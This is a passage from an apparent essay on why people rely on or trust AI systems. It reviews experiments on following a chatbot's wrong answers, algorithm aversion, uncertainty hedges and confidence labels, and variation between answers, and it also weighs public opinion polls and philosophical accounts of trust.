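The different situations may explain why this result differs from Dietvorst and colleagues' without invoking faith. People choosing a forecaster had time to think, had two clear options, and had watched the model make the same kind of forecast they were about to rely on. People in the corridor were in a hurry and had seen the robot fail at a different task.

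### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people following wrong answers from a language model. They gave participants seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

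In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the AI and consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the AI also made people more confident in their answers, with an average rating of 77%, compared with 65.3% among the 121 people who worked alone.

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the AI's influence, because many participants would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right, while people with access to a faulty AI got 31.5% right, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. If the AI made no difference when nobody consulted it, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of problems on which people did consult it. Accuracy on those problems must then have fallen by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), or about 27 right answers for every 100 consultations. In most of the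 other cases where people gave the AI's answer, they would have been wrong without it.

These participants also seem mostly not to have noticed the AI's errors, rather than noticing them and following it anyway. Nobody told them which answers were right, and their confidence did not clearly fall as the number of faulty answers rose. This fits what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which, unlike faith, doesn't require a person to care whether the AI is right.

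In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. The limit lowered the share of right answers from people working without the AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it hardly changed how often people who consulted a faulty AI followed it (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). A shortage of time is therefore not the main reason people followed wrong answers here, though it may still explain what people did in Robinette's corridor. When participants rejected the AI's answer, those with the time limit were less likely to replace it with the right one.

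The third experiment comes closest to testing how people respond to errors they know about. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they were right, so they found out at once if they had followed a wrong answer from the AI. These participants rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group.

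Participants received the feedback and payment together, so either could have caused the change. But unlike the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, they didn't turn against the AI in general. They followed its right answers slightly more often than the control group did (92.2% versus 87.6%). This suggests that they thought harder about each problem. If 20 cents and a message are enough to make people examine an answer, they had been accepting answers more from lack of effort than from faith.

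Even with feedback and payment, participants gave the AI's wrong answer in 57.7% of the cases where they consulted it. Some of them probably could not solve the problem, or found the same tempting answer themselves. Without the AI, participants in this group still got 35.8% of answers wrong. Others may have had a long and mostly good record with chatbots, which a few errors should not have changed much. Some may have had faith in AI, but the published averages cannot identify them because they combine answers from before and after a participant first saw the AI fail. A test of faith needs to compare the same person's behaviour before and after that failure.

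The link Shaw and Nave found between trusting AI and following its wrong answers is not evidence of faith. Participants rated their trust after doing the problems, so relying on the AI may have raised their ratings. The questionnaire also asked about trust rather than faith, and either could have produced a high score.

### Ruling out the other explanations

To find faith in behaviour, researchers would have to remove the other reasons for following a machine that has failed. Each reason suggests its own remedy:

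| Why someone keeps following | What should make her reconsider |
|---|---|
| She has not noticed the errors | Telling her about them |
| She follows out of habit | Making her choose afresh each time |
| She is short of time | Removing the deadline |
| She has no alternative | Giving her one that works |
| The machine's overall record is still good | A longer run of errors |
| She has faith in it | Ordinarily, none of these |

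Dietvorst and colleagues dealt with most of these problems, since their participants had time, could see the errors and made a deliberate choice between two forecasters. But the model was the better forecaster, so following it would not have been a sign of faith. In a better test, the machine would start well and then get worse until it was clearly less accurate than the alternative, and participants would lose money by staying with it.

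Researchers would also need to ask participants how accurate they think the machine is. One participant may follow the machine while admitting that it is now usually wrong. If she flatly disbelieves its next answer, neither Faulkner nor Howard-Snyder would say she has faith that the answer is right. Another participant may still say the machine is accurate after twenty errors in a row. She could have faith, or she could be bad at estimating accuracy.

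Measuring whether people wanted the machine to be right would help to separate these last two possibilities, but none of the experiments did so. Researchers could ask half of the participants to help design the machine and give the other half the same machine ready-made, then show both groups the same errors. Poor estimating should affect both groups equally. If the designers discounted the errors more, a likely explanation would be that they wanted the machine to succeed, though they might also know something about it that the others did not. The researchers would have to keep the participants' estimates private and pay them for accuracy, because a designer may defend a machine in public to protect her reputation, as the Post Office may have done with Horizon.

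A final test could use Buchak's definition of faith. Before each decision, researchers could offer to show participants, immediately and for free, whether the machine's next answer was right. People who only predict that the machine will succeed have good reason to look. If someone repeatedly declined but said she cared about the result, it would be hard to attribute her reliance on the machine to habit or haste.

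## How uncertainty about outputs changes reliance

Outside an experiment, people can rarely find out easily whether a machine's next answer is right, so they have to decide how far to rely on it while they are still uncertain. Suppose the driver's app estimates that the back road will take 38 minutes. She may doubt this because a tractor could pull out in front of her, which no app could predict, or because the app's map could be out of date. Or she may ask again, get 45 minutes, and wonder which figure to believe.

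The tractor is an example of uncertainty in the world the app is predicting. The old map makes it uncertain whether this particular answer is right. The two figures show variation between answers to the same question. Any of these can occur without the others. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, but a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance has made no mistake. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, even though there is no uncertainty about which city is the capital.

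The useful ways to respond to doubt also vary. A newer map may show a driver that a road is closed, but it can't show her a tractor on the road ahead. Asking the app again helps only if its errors differ from one answer to the next.

### Forecasts that nobody could get exactly right

Dietvorst and colleagues earlier found that people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found across nine studies with 4,820 participants that people were also less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict.

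*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, from the researchers' own business school, Chicago Booth, describes how some of the studies worked. Participants did forecasting tasks with different levels of uncertainty and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best available strategy but, like any forecaster, was less likely to be exactly right when uncertainty was higher. As uncertainty rose, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

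Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels bigger to people than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) represents such preferences by a penalty equal to the error raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is one half, the penalty is the square root of the error, so an error of 9 is only three times as bad as an error of 1.

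Suppose the driver judges forecasts of her journey time in this way, and compares the app's forecasts with her own:

| Road | Forecaster | Error in minutes | Average error | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | App | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Motorway | Driver | 0 or 9, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Hills | App | Always 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Hills | Driver | 0 or 25, equally often | 12.5 | 2.5 |

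The app's average error is 3.5 minutes smaller than hers on both roads. But under the square-root penalty, the app does better on the motorway and she does better in the hills. She regards an error of 25 minutes as less than twice as bad as an error of 9, and the app is never nearly right in the hills, so she would rather risk her own guess there.

This preference can be reasonable. For someone with a flight to catch, missing it by five minutes is as bad as missing it by an hour. But for a shop manager ordering stock, each extra unsold item costs money. Chicago Booth warns that managers who pass over a better forecast in the hope of a perfect one may face higher inventory costs.

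Participants could also be wrong about their own chances. The table assumes that the driver is exactly right half the time even in the hills, which few drivers would be. When outcomes are distributed symmetrically around a single peak, the forecast with the smallest average error is also the most likely to be exactly right, so anyone who departs from it in the hope of a perfect forecast makes one less likely.

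Dietvorst's later paper reports 16 more studies and suggests that some of the fault lies in how engineers build algorithms. In one study, 250 people learned how many of the five petals on each of 35 flowers had spots, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. About 68% predicted within half a petal of 5. A model that minimises squared error, a standard method, would predict 3.2 spotted petals, which no flower can have. Participants don't seem to have been confused, since in two similar studies those who were better with numbers were more likely to choose a most common value. In other experiments, with money at stake, people preferred models built to be right more often over models built to avoid large errors.

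In Dietvorst and Bharti's studies, participants relied on the algorithm less as it became less accurate, but their reliance should have depended on how it compared with the alternative, which had also become less accurate. Participants who had doubts could only choose a forecaster. They couldn't check the forecast because, as Chicago Booth points out, nobody can know next quarter's demand until the quarter ends.

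### Chatbots that say "I'm not sure, but"

People who doubt a particular answer can often look it up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty lead them to do so. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest saw no such hedges.

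People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw none (74.8% against 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). The impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI got the most right (74.2%), which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People who simply lost confidence in hedged answers would therefore have given up right ones about as readily as wrong ones. Because the questions had only two possible answers, the results show how often people agreed with the AI in each case:

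| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement with right answers by 3 points and with wrong answers by 8.4. Checking probably explains part of this difference. With that hedge, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of answers, up from 23%, and some wrote that the AI's doubt had prompted them to search. The impersonal hedge seems more to have simply made people less confident in the answers, since it lowered agreement with right answers nearly as much as with wrong ones. These comparisons are exploratory, and the estimates are rough.

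The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. In the first-person group, participants got 73.6% of questions right when the AI's answer had no hedge, and slightly more (75.7%) when it did. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. If this comparison is fair, most of the benefit came from learning that the AI could be unsure.

Random hedges helped partly because the AI was so often wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate system, the 3-point loss on right answers would outweigh the 8.4-point gain on wrong ones once the system was right more than about 74% of the time (8.4 ÷ 11.4). For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. A more accurate chatbot would therefore have to hedge mainly on the answers it is likely to get wrong.

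Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, gets 20 wrong, and hedges on 25 of the 100. If it hedges at random, about 5 of the hedged answers will be wrong. If it hedges mainly on answers that are more likely to be wrong, 15 of the hedged answers might be wrong. A user who checks only the hedged answers makes 25 checks in either case, but catches about 10 more errors in the second.

First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but barely changed their beliefs about its competence and good intentions (3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with them). In Lee and See's terms, the hedges changed people's intentions more than their beliefs.

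The exact wording in front of an answer also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published percentages go up in steps of 4 points, which suggests only about 25 responses to each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance, and an AI company could produce it by changing a few words without making the answer more accurate.

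### What the model's confidence is and what users think it is

Hedges can follow accuracy only if a language model has some indication of whether it is right. The probabilities it assigns to possible answers provide some indication, but users normally see only its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach users. They showed 301 people answers from three models that are now well out of date. Each participant saw 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and estimated the probability that the model's answer to each was correct.

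In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations and were worse than the models at judging whether answers were right. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

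In the second experiment, 179 participants saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The answers came with a long explanation (typically around 100 words), a short one, or none. People were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected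 were right 39% of the time.

The participants mostly lacked specialised knowledge and were told to use what they knew together with the model's answer. So when they read an honest "I am not sure", they learned that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to use. Kim's participants could search the internet, and some did. The two studies suggest that stated uncertainty improves decisions only if people have something better to rely on. Otherwise it makes their confidence more accurate, which may still help if they can put off the decision or ask someone else.

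### Newer experiments on confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several ways to convey doubt other than prose warnings, including labels such as "high confidence", percentages, and information about sources. Their experiment had 5,151 participants, over ten times as many as Kim's, and covered questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Participants rated a chatbot's answer before and after learning whether it was correct.

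The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effect disappeared once they knew whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. It makes sense that the indicators stopped affecting judgements of the answer, since a percentage adds nothing once you know the truth, but it makes less sense that they stopped affecting trust in the chatbot. If a chatbot shows 30% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong, the user has had a useful warning and has some reason to trust its next percentage more than if it had shown 85%.

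Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who said they could accept low confidence in a right answer but thought high confidence in a wrong one was serious. One 17-year-old said he would probably stop using AI if that happened. Stopping after a single case would be an overreaction, because even when a chatbot's confidence is accurate, about one in seven of the answers it gives with 85% confidence should be wrong.

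The interviews also suggest why the effects might be small. Some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. For a ten-sentence answer, 85% could mean that the whole answer is probably right, or that one or two sentences are certainly wrong. One woman took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to check it herself.

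Others used confidence more sensibly, as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself". But in a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people who check answers usually search elsewhere or look at sources, and seldom use the AI's stated confidence. The experiment measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show whether any of the labels would have made them check more.

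Links to sources give people something to check. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. Links can therefore increase confidence even in people who never open them. Participants who verified the sources also got better at telling when they could rely on the AI, although they still followed some wrong answers.

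Measures meant to improve reliance, including expressions of confidence, often fail. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, 5 reported that the intervention made it worse, and 6 reported no explicit effect. Warren and colleagues mention one study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Based on Kim's experiment, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges to designers, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

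### Different answers to the same question

A chatbot can also reveal its uncertainty without stating it, by giving different answers when someone asks the same question again. If the question has only one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. But variation isn't always a fault, since a chess engine may choose different openings and still win every game.

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*,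 the best of them was GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%.

These figures don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Some of the fall also follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

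A score for single tries doesn't show whether a system repeats the same errors. Suppose two systems are each right 97% of the time. One always gets the same 3 questions in 100 wrong. The other has a 3% chance of error every time it is asked any question. Users of the first can learn which questions to avoid, but asking again will never reveal a mistake. Users of the second can't rule out an error on any question, but they can catch most errors by asking twice. The best models on Kelly's test seem to be more like the second system, since each got at least one answer right in every group. But their errors were spread unevenly. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, so a user has more reason to check what a model says about a picture than what it says about a text.

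Running a test only once can also make two models look more alike than they are. In an experiment reported in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), two models' first-run scores were too close to separate with confidence. On repeated runs, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 of one set of problems every time, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. Users cannot always remove this variation by setting the randomness in a model's choice of words to zero. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that models running on companies' servers still varied at that setting.

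Suppose a user asks the second system the same yes-or-no question twice and gets a yes and a no. One of the answers must be wrong, so her confidence in each should fall from 97% to 50%. If she asks a third time and the system's errors are independent, the answer that comes up twice has a 97% chance of being right. Her opinion of the system as a whole should hardly change, because a system with 97% accuracy and independent errors will contradict itself on about 6% of the questions she asks twice.

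In practice, a model's errors may not be independent, and then its most common answer can mislead. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples from a small model that answered multiple-choice maths problems and then seven rewordings of each. The model got an easy square-root problem wrong at first but got all seven rewordings right, so anyone who asked again would probably have found the mistake. On a harder problem about complex numbers, its first answer, E, was right. For the rewordings, it chose A three times and E twice, and twice gave no answer. A user who went by the most common of those seven answers would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but she could still have seen from the disagreement that she needed to check the answer some other way.

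Kelly and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results can't show whether users respond sensibly to variation. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which seeing inconsistent outputs lowered people's view of the AI's abilities but improved their comprehension. The lower opinion may have been justified if people had overestimated the AI's consistency. But most users who ask a question only once will never see the inconsistency and will have to judge the answer by how confident it sounds.

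## Why people say they distrust AI and use it anyway

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, yet Americans are much more likely to expect AI to harm society than to help it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 49% of respondents used chatbots. 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

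It is tempting to conclude that people use a technology they distrust, but these totals don't show that the same people do both. Since 49% and 40% add up to less than 100%, it is possible in principle that no chatbot user expects AI to harm society. Other figures do guarantee some overlap. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of the same sample distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. The smallest possible overlap with the 49% who use chatbots follows from subtraction:

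| View | Share of adults | Adults who must hold it and use chatbots | As a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will harm society | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Distrust companies | 59% | at least 8% | at least 16% |
| Distrust government regulation | 67% | at least 16% | at least 33% |

The real overlaps are probably larger. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, while most people who don't use chatbots are 50 or older.

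The share of people counted as AI users also depends on how the question is worded. Before 2026, Pew Research Center asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said yes in 2024. If the 2026 question leaves out people who tried one once and gave up, use has grown by more than the 16-point difference between the two surveys. In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, only 24% of Americans use AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn.

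Questions about trust vary even more. Some are about a chatbot's answers, some about the companies that make chatbots, and some about what AI will do to the world. A person can answer each differently without contradicting herself.

### Trust in the answers

Most people who get information from AI say they trust it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted what it told them. The figure was 76% among people who wanted advice and 72% among people who wanted news.

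These percentages leave out everyone who avoids AI because they distrust it. Figures for the whole population are lower. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 29% of people in six countries said they trusted ChatGPT, and 22% had used it in the past week. At least 7% must therefore have trusted it without using it that week, a pattern that attracts less attention than use without trust.

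Even small differences in wording may affect how much trust users report. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (The Decoder, 2026) describes another Reuters Institute survey from the same year, in which only 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news. The two surveys covered different countries, which may explain part of the gap between 44% and 72%. But some people may also take "AI-generated news" to mean articles written entirely by a machine, and they can dislike that idea while still trusting a chatbot's summary of the news. Only 12% of people in the nine countries were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, according to *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

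Trust doesn't seem to be the main reason people turn to AI. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they used it, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 56% chose being able to converse with it. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Simon concludes that trust isn't central to why people rely on these systems. That may be true, but the reliability option was a comparison, so someone who thinks a chatbot is as reliable as a search engine would not choose it. Trust can also matter without being a reason anyone would give. People take a lift because it is quicker than the stairs, and few would mention its safety, but they would take the stairs if they thought the lift might fall.

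### Trust in the makers

Polls find considerable distrust of the organisations behind AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people also distrusted the executives who promote the technology. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that Americans are sceptical of AI companies even as more of them ask chatbots about their health.

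In November 2026 the polling company YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The question is about people, who can make and break commitments, so the answers could reflect person-directed trust, but they could also reflect something else. A respondent who thinks the leaders are honest but likely to misjudge the risks might give the same low rating as one who thinks they are brilliant but selfish.

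A second question combines trust in the chatbot with trust in the government that runs it. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) concerns a chatbot "run by the federal government" that answers questions about government services. People who would not trust it might expect it to get the rules on tax credits wrong, or they might expect correct answers but worry that officials would keep a record of what they typed. A more accurate chatbot would address only the first worry.

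People who distrust a company have reason to doubt its chatbot's answers mainly when the company could gain from a wrong one. A user who distrusts a company that sells phones can believe its chatbot about the boiling point of ethanol but doubt its advice on which phone to buy. A poll covering both kinds of question could show whether people who distrust AI companies make this distinction.

### Expecting harm from AI

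Whether AI will be good for society is a different question again, because AI could do harm by working well. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which presents charts from that year's AI Index report, shows that 64% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. A translator who expects to lose her job to AI presumably thinks it translates well, or well enough for her clients, so her pessimism is no evidence that she would distrust its translations.

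Her worries about AI's effect on society also give her little reason to stop using it, since one person's use makes almost no difference. For the same reason, commuters who think there are too many cars still drive to work.

People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 31% of Pew's respondents expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 23% for the better. That gap is 8 points, compared with 24 points for society. On both questions the largest group chose neither (46% for personal effects and 44% for society), so pessimists were a minority each time.

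Results differ with the question and the place. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, while *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) finds that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones. Opinions also depend on what the AI is for. In Stanford HAI's comparison, 44% of American adults expected AI to benefit medical care over 20 years, but only 24% expected it to benefit schools. AI experts were much more hopeful about both (84% and 61%).

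People asked whether they trust "AI" in general may combine their views of different systems into one answer. The largest survey of this kind, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, had 48,340 respondents. Everett and colleagues report that almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but that people trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. They think pollsters should ask, "Trust which AI to do what?" One person answering the general question may be thinking of a chatbot that helps with recipes, and another of the software that rejected her job application.

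### When stated trust and behaviour come apart

Some evidence suggests that how much people say they trust an adviser may not match how much that same adviser influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, a preprint by Claessens and colleagues (2026), tested 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants judged moral dilemmas and received advice from either a human or an AI. They said they trusted the AI advisers less, but according to Everett and colleagues, they changed their judgements about as much after advice from an AI as from a person.

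Responses depended on whether the advice was utilitarian or deontological. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever produces the most good overall, even at one person's expense, while deontological advice follows moral rules, such as a rule against using one person to save others. People preferred human advisers especially when the advice was utilitarian, and moved towards the AI's advice especially when it was deontological. In both what they said and what they did, people seem to have been more receptive to an AI that followed rules, so their stated trust and behaviour were at least somewhat related.

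People may also trust an AI less than a human without distrusting it. A participant who would rate a human adviser 6 out of 7 and an AI 5 trusts both, and might reasonably give some weight to either. Or she may have found the advice convincing without trusting its source, as one can accept a good argument from a known liar. But Everett and colleagues cite other work in which AI moral advice persuaded people even when it came without good reasons, which suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Or perhaps any suggestion makes people reconsider. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the same advice and telling them that a computer had picked it at random. If they changed their judgments just as much, the change would not be a sign of trust in the adviser.

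The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a related study of people in India and in countries belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. Indian participants trusted the abilities of human experts more, while OECD participants trusted those of AI advisers more. But in both cultures, people showed little preference for advice from one over the other. This counts against a simple reading of the moral study, that people are prejudiced against machines but forget this once they start work. People may say they trust either humans or AI more, and it can still make little difference to what they choose.

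The opposite also happens. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but didn't use it, perhaps because new technology made them anxious or a mistake could have had serious consequences. They conclude that policymakers should not treat the use of AI as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

Comparisons between countries suggest a closer link between trust and use. In Stanford HAI's chart of trust in AI and intentional use of it at work, India and Nigeria rank highest on both, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both. Trust may lead people to use AI, or using it may lead them to trust it. Everett and colleagues warn that survey response styles vary between cultures, which could also explain some of the link. A pattern among countries needn't hold among individuals. Among Americans, the age group most pessimistic about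 AI is also one of the keenest to use chatbots.

Survey questions about use are a weak measure of reliance. A student who asks a chatbot for the causes of the First World War and then ignores the answer has used it but not relied on it. Someone who lets an AI agent book her flights is relying on it, but Simon reports that using agents is still much rarer. Only 14% of people in the nine countries had used one for a real task in the past week. Distrust could explain this, but many people may not have had a task for an agent.

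### Reliance without a choice

People sometimes use AI without having decided to. In the nine-country survey, 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers in a search engine during the past week. Most of them were presumably just searching, and the answer appeared above the results. Their use may not mean that they chose AI despite distrusting it.

Luhmann offered terms for this in a 1988 essay that distinguished trust from confidence. People have confidence when they expect things to go well and don't consider alternatives, as when they leave home in the morning without a weapon. People trust when they see that they could be disappointed and could avoid the risk, but go ahead anyway, as a parent does by hiring a babysitter instead of staying home. Luhmann thought people would also place blame differently in the two cases. If the babysitter falls asleep, the parent may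 regret hiring her. Someone whose confidence turns out to be mistaken blames other people or circumstances, because she made no decision to regret.

Luhmann's categories differ from Nguyen's. In Nguyen's account, someone who walks on the pavement without thinking about it trusts the pavement. For Luhmann she has confidence in it, and would begin to trust it only if she noticed a crack, considered crossing the road and decided to carry on.

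Suppose a large employer uses software to decide which job applications its managers will read, and offers no other way to apply. An applicant who never thinks about how the employer sorts applications has confidence in Luhmann's sense. If she knows about the software but chooses this employer over a similar one where a person reads every application, she is trusting the software. Luhmann's distinction does not quite cover a third applicant, who knows about the software and thinks it unfair, but applies because every employer in her field uses something similar. She lacks confidence because she has considered the alternatives, and she isn't trusting the software either, because she couldn't have avoided the risk. Like the subpostmasters, she goes along with the system because she has to.

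If a pollster asked these applicants whether they trusted the software, the third might say no and the other two yes. The third would keep applying anyway, which shows only that she needs a job. It would be a mistake to treat her as an example of people saying one thing and doing another, because nothing she could do in this job market would express her distrust. The places to look for it are outside the job search, in whether she complains, appeals or votes for a party that promises to regulate the software.

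People's behaviour would reveal more about their trust in AI if they had a practical alternative. If the employer let applicants ask for a person to read their application, those who still chose the software would be showing some trust in it, or at least that they distrusted it less than the manager. But if a human reader took six months, some applicants might choose the software only because they were short of money and couldn't wait. Pollsters who ask people whether they trust AI could also ask, "Could you have asked for a person to decide instead?"

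Alternatives can also disappear gradually. A student who starts using a chatbot after comparing it with a textbook trusts it in Luhmann's sense. Five years later, if she no longer owns textbooks and her search engine shows an AI answer first, she may have stopped considering anything else. She could still give a pollster the same answer she would have given at the start.

### How the four views read the same answers

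A woman who uses a chatbot every day might tell a pollster that she trusts its answers, distrusts the company that makes it and expects AI to harm society. Her replies are consistent, but the four views describe her differently.

Ryan would say that the user relies on the chatbot and distrusts the company, the only party here that could betray her. When she says she trusts the answers, she means she expects them to be right. On this view, the survey results are roughly what one would expect from people who understand what a chatbot is. But a pollster who uses "trust" for answers, companies and leaders gives respondents no way to distinguish relying on something from trusting it.

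For Nguyen, whether a user trusts a chatbot depends on whether she questions its answers when she gets them, so her survey replies are weak evidence of her trust. In the survey that The Decoder describes, only 4% of users regularly clicked through to the original sources. Many people who call AI untrustworthy may hardly ever check it, like the researcher who knows memory is unreliable but never doubts her own. But users who rarely click may still question the answers. In 2025, the Reuters Institute found that many people checked AI answers about health and politics against traditional sources, which they could do without following the chatbot's links.

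Faith is harder to find in these figures. Someone who uses a chatbot because it is quick, and says she distrusts its makers, shows no sign of wanting it to be right for its own sake. Faith is perhaps more likely among the 21% who think AI is more reliable than other sources, but some of them may have compared the sources and reached the correct conclusion.

Engineers who care only about appropriate reliance would ask how often the answers were right, which a survey of attitudes can't measure. If a chatbot is nearly always right about the things users ask, the 25% who don't trust it may be too cautious, but if it is right half the time, they have understood it better than the 75% who do.

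To separate these readings, researchers could follow up people who acted on a chatbot's answer last week and have since learned that it was wrong. They could ask each person four things:

1. Before you acted, did you wonder whether the answer might be wrong?
2. Who or what, if anything, let you down?
3. How many of its next 100 answers to similar questions do you expect to be right?
4. Apart from any use you had for the answer, did you want the chatbot to be right?

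Someone who says she never wondered may have had the attitude Nguyen describes. If she says the chatbot let her down, and insists she doesn't mean the company, then at least some people react to machines in a way Ryan reserves for people, though he could still call the reaction a mistake. The third and fourth questions bear on faith, which becomes a plausible explanation if she cared whether the chatbot was right and her estimate hardly falls even after many such errors.

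Engineers would need a record of the answers, including those she rejected, and a way to check which were right. Such a record would also improve on the first question, because people may not remember whether they doubted an answer a week ago. With users' permission, researchers could see whether users had opened a source or searched elsewhere before acting.
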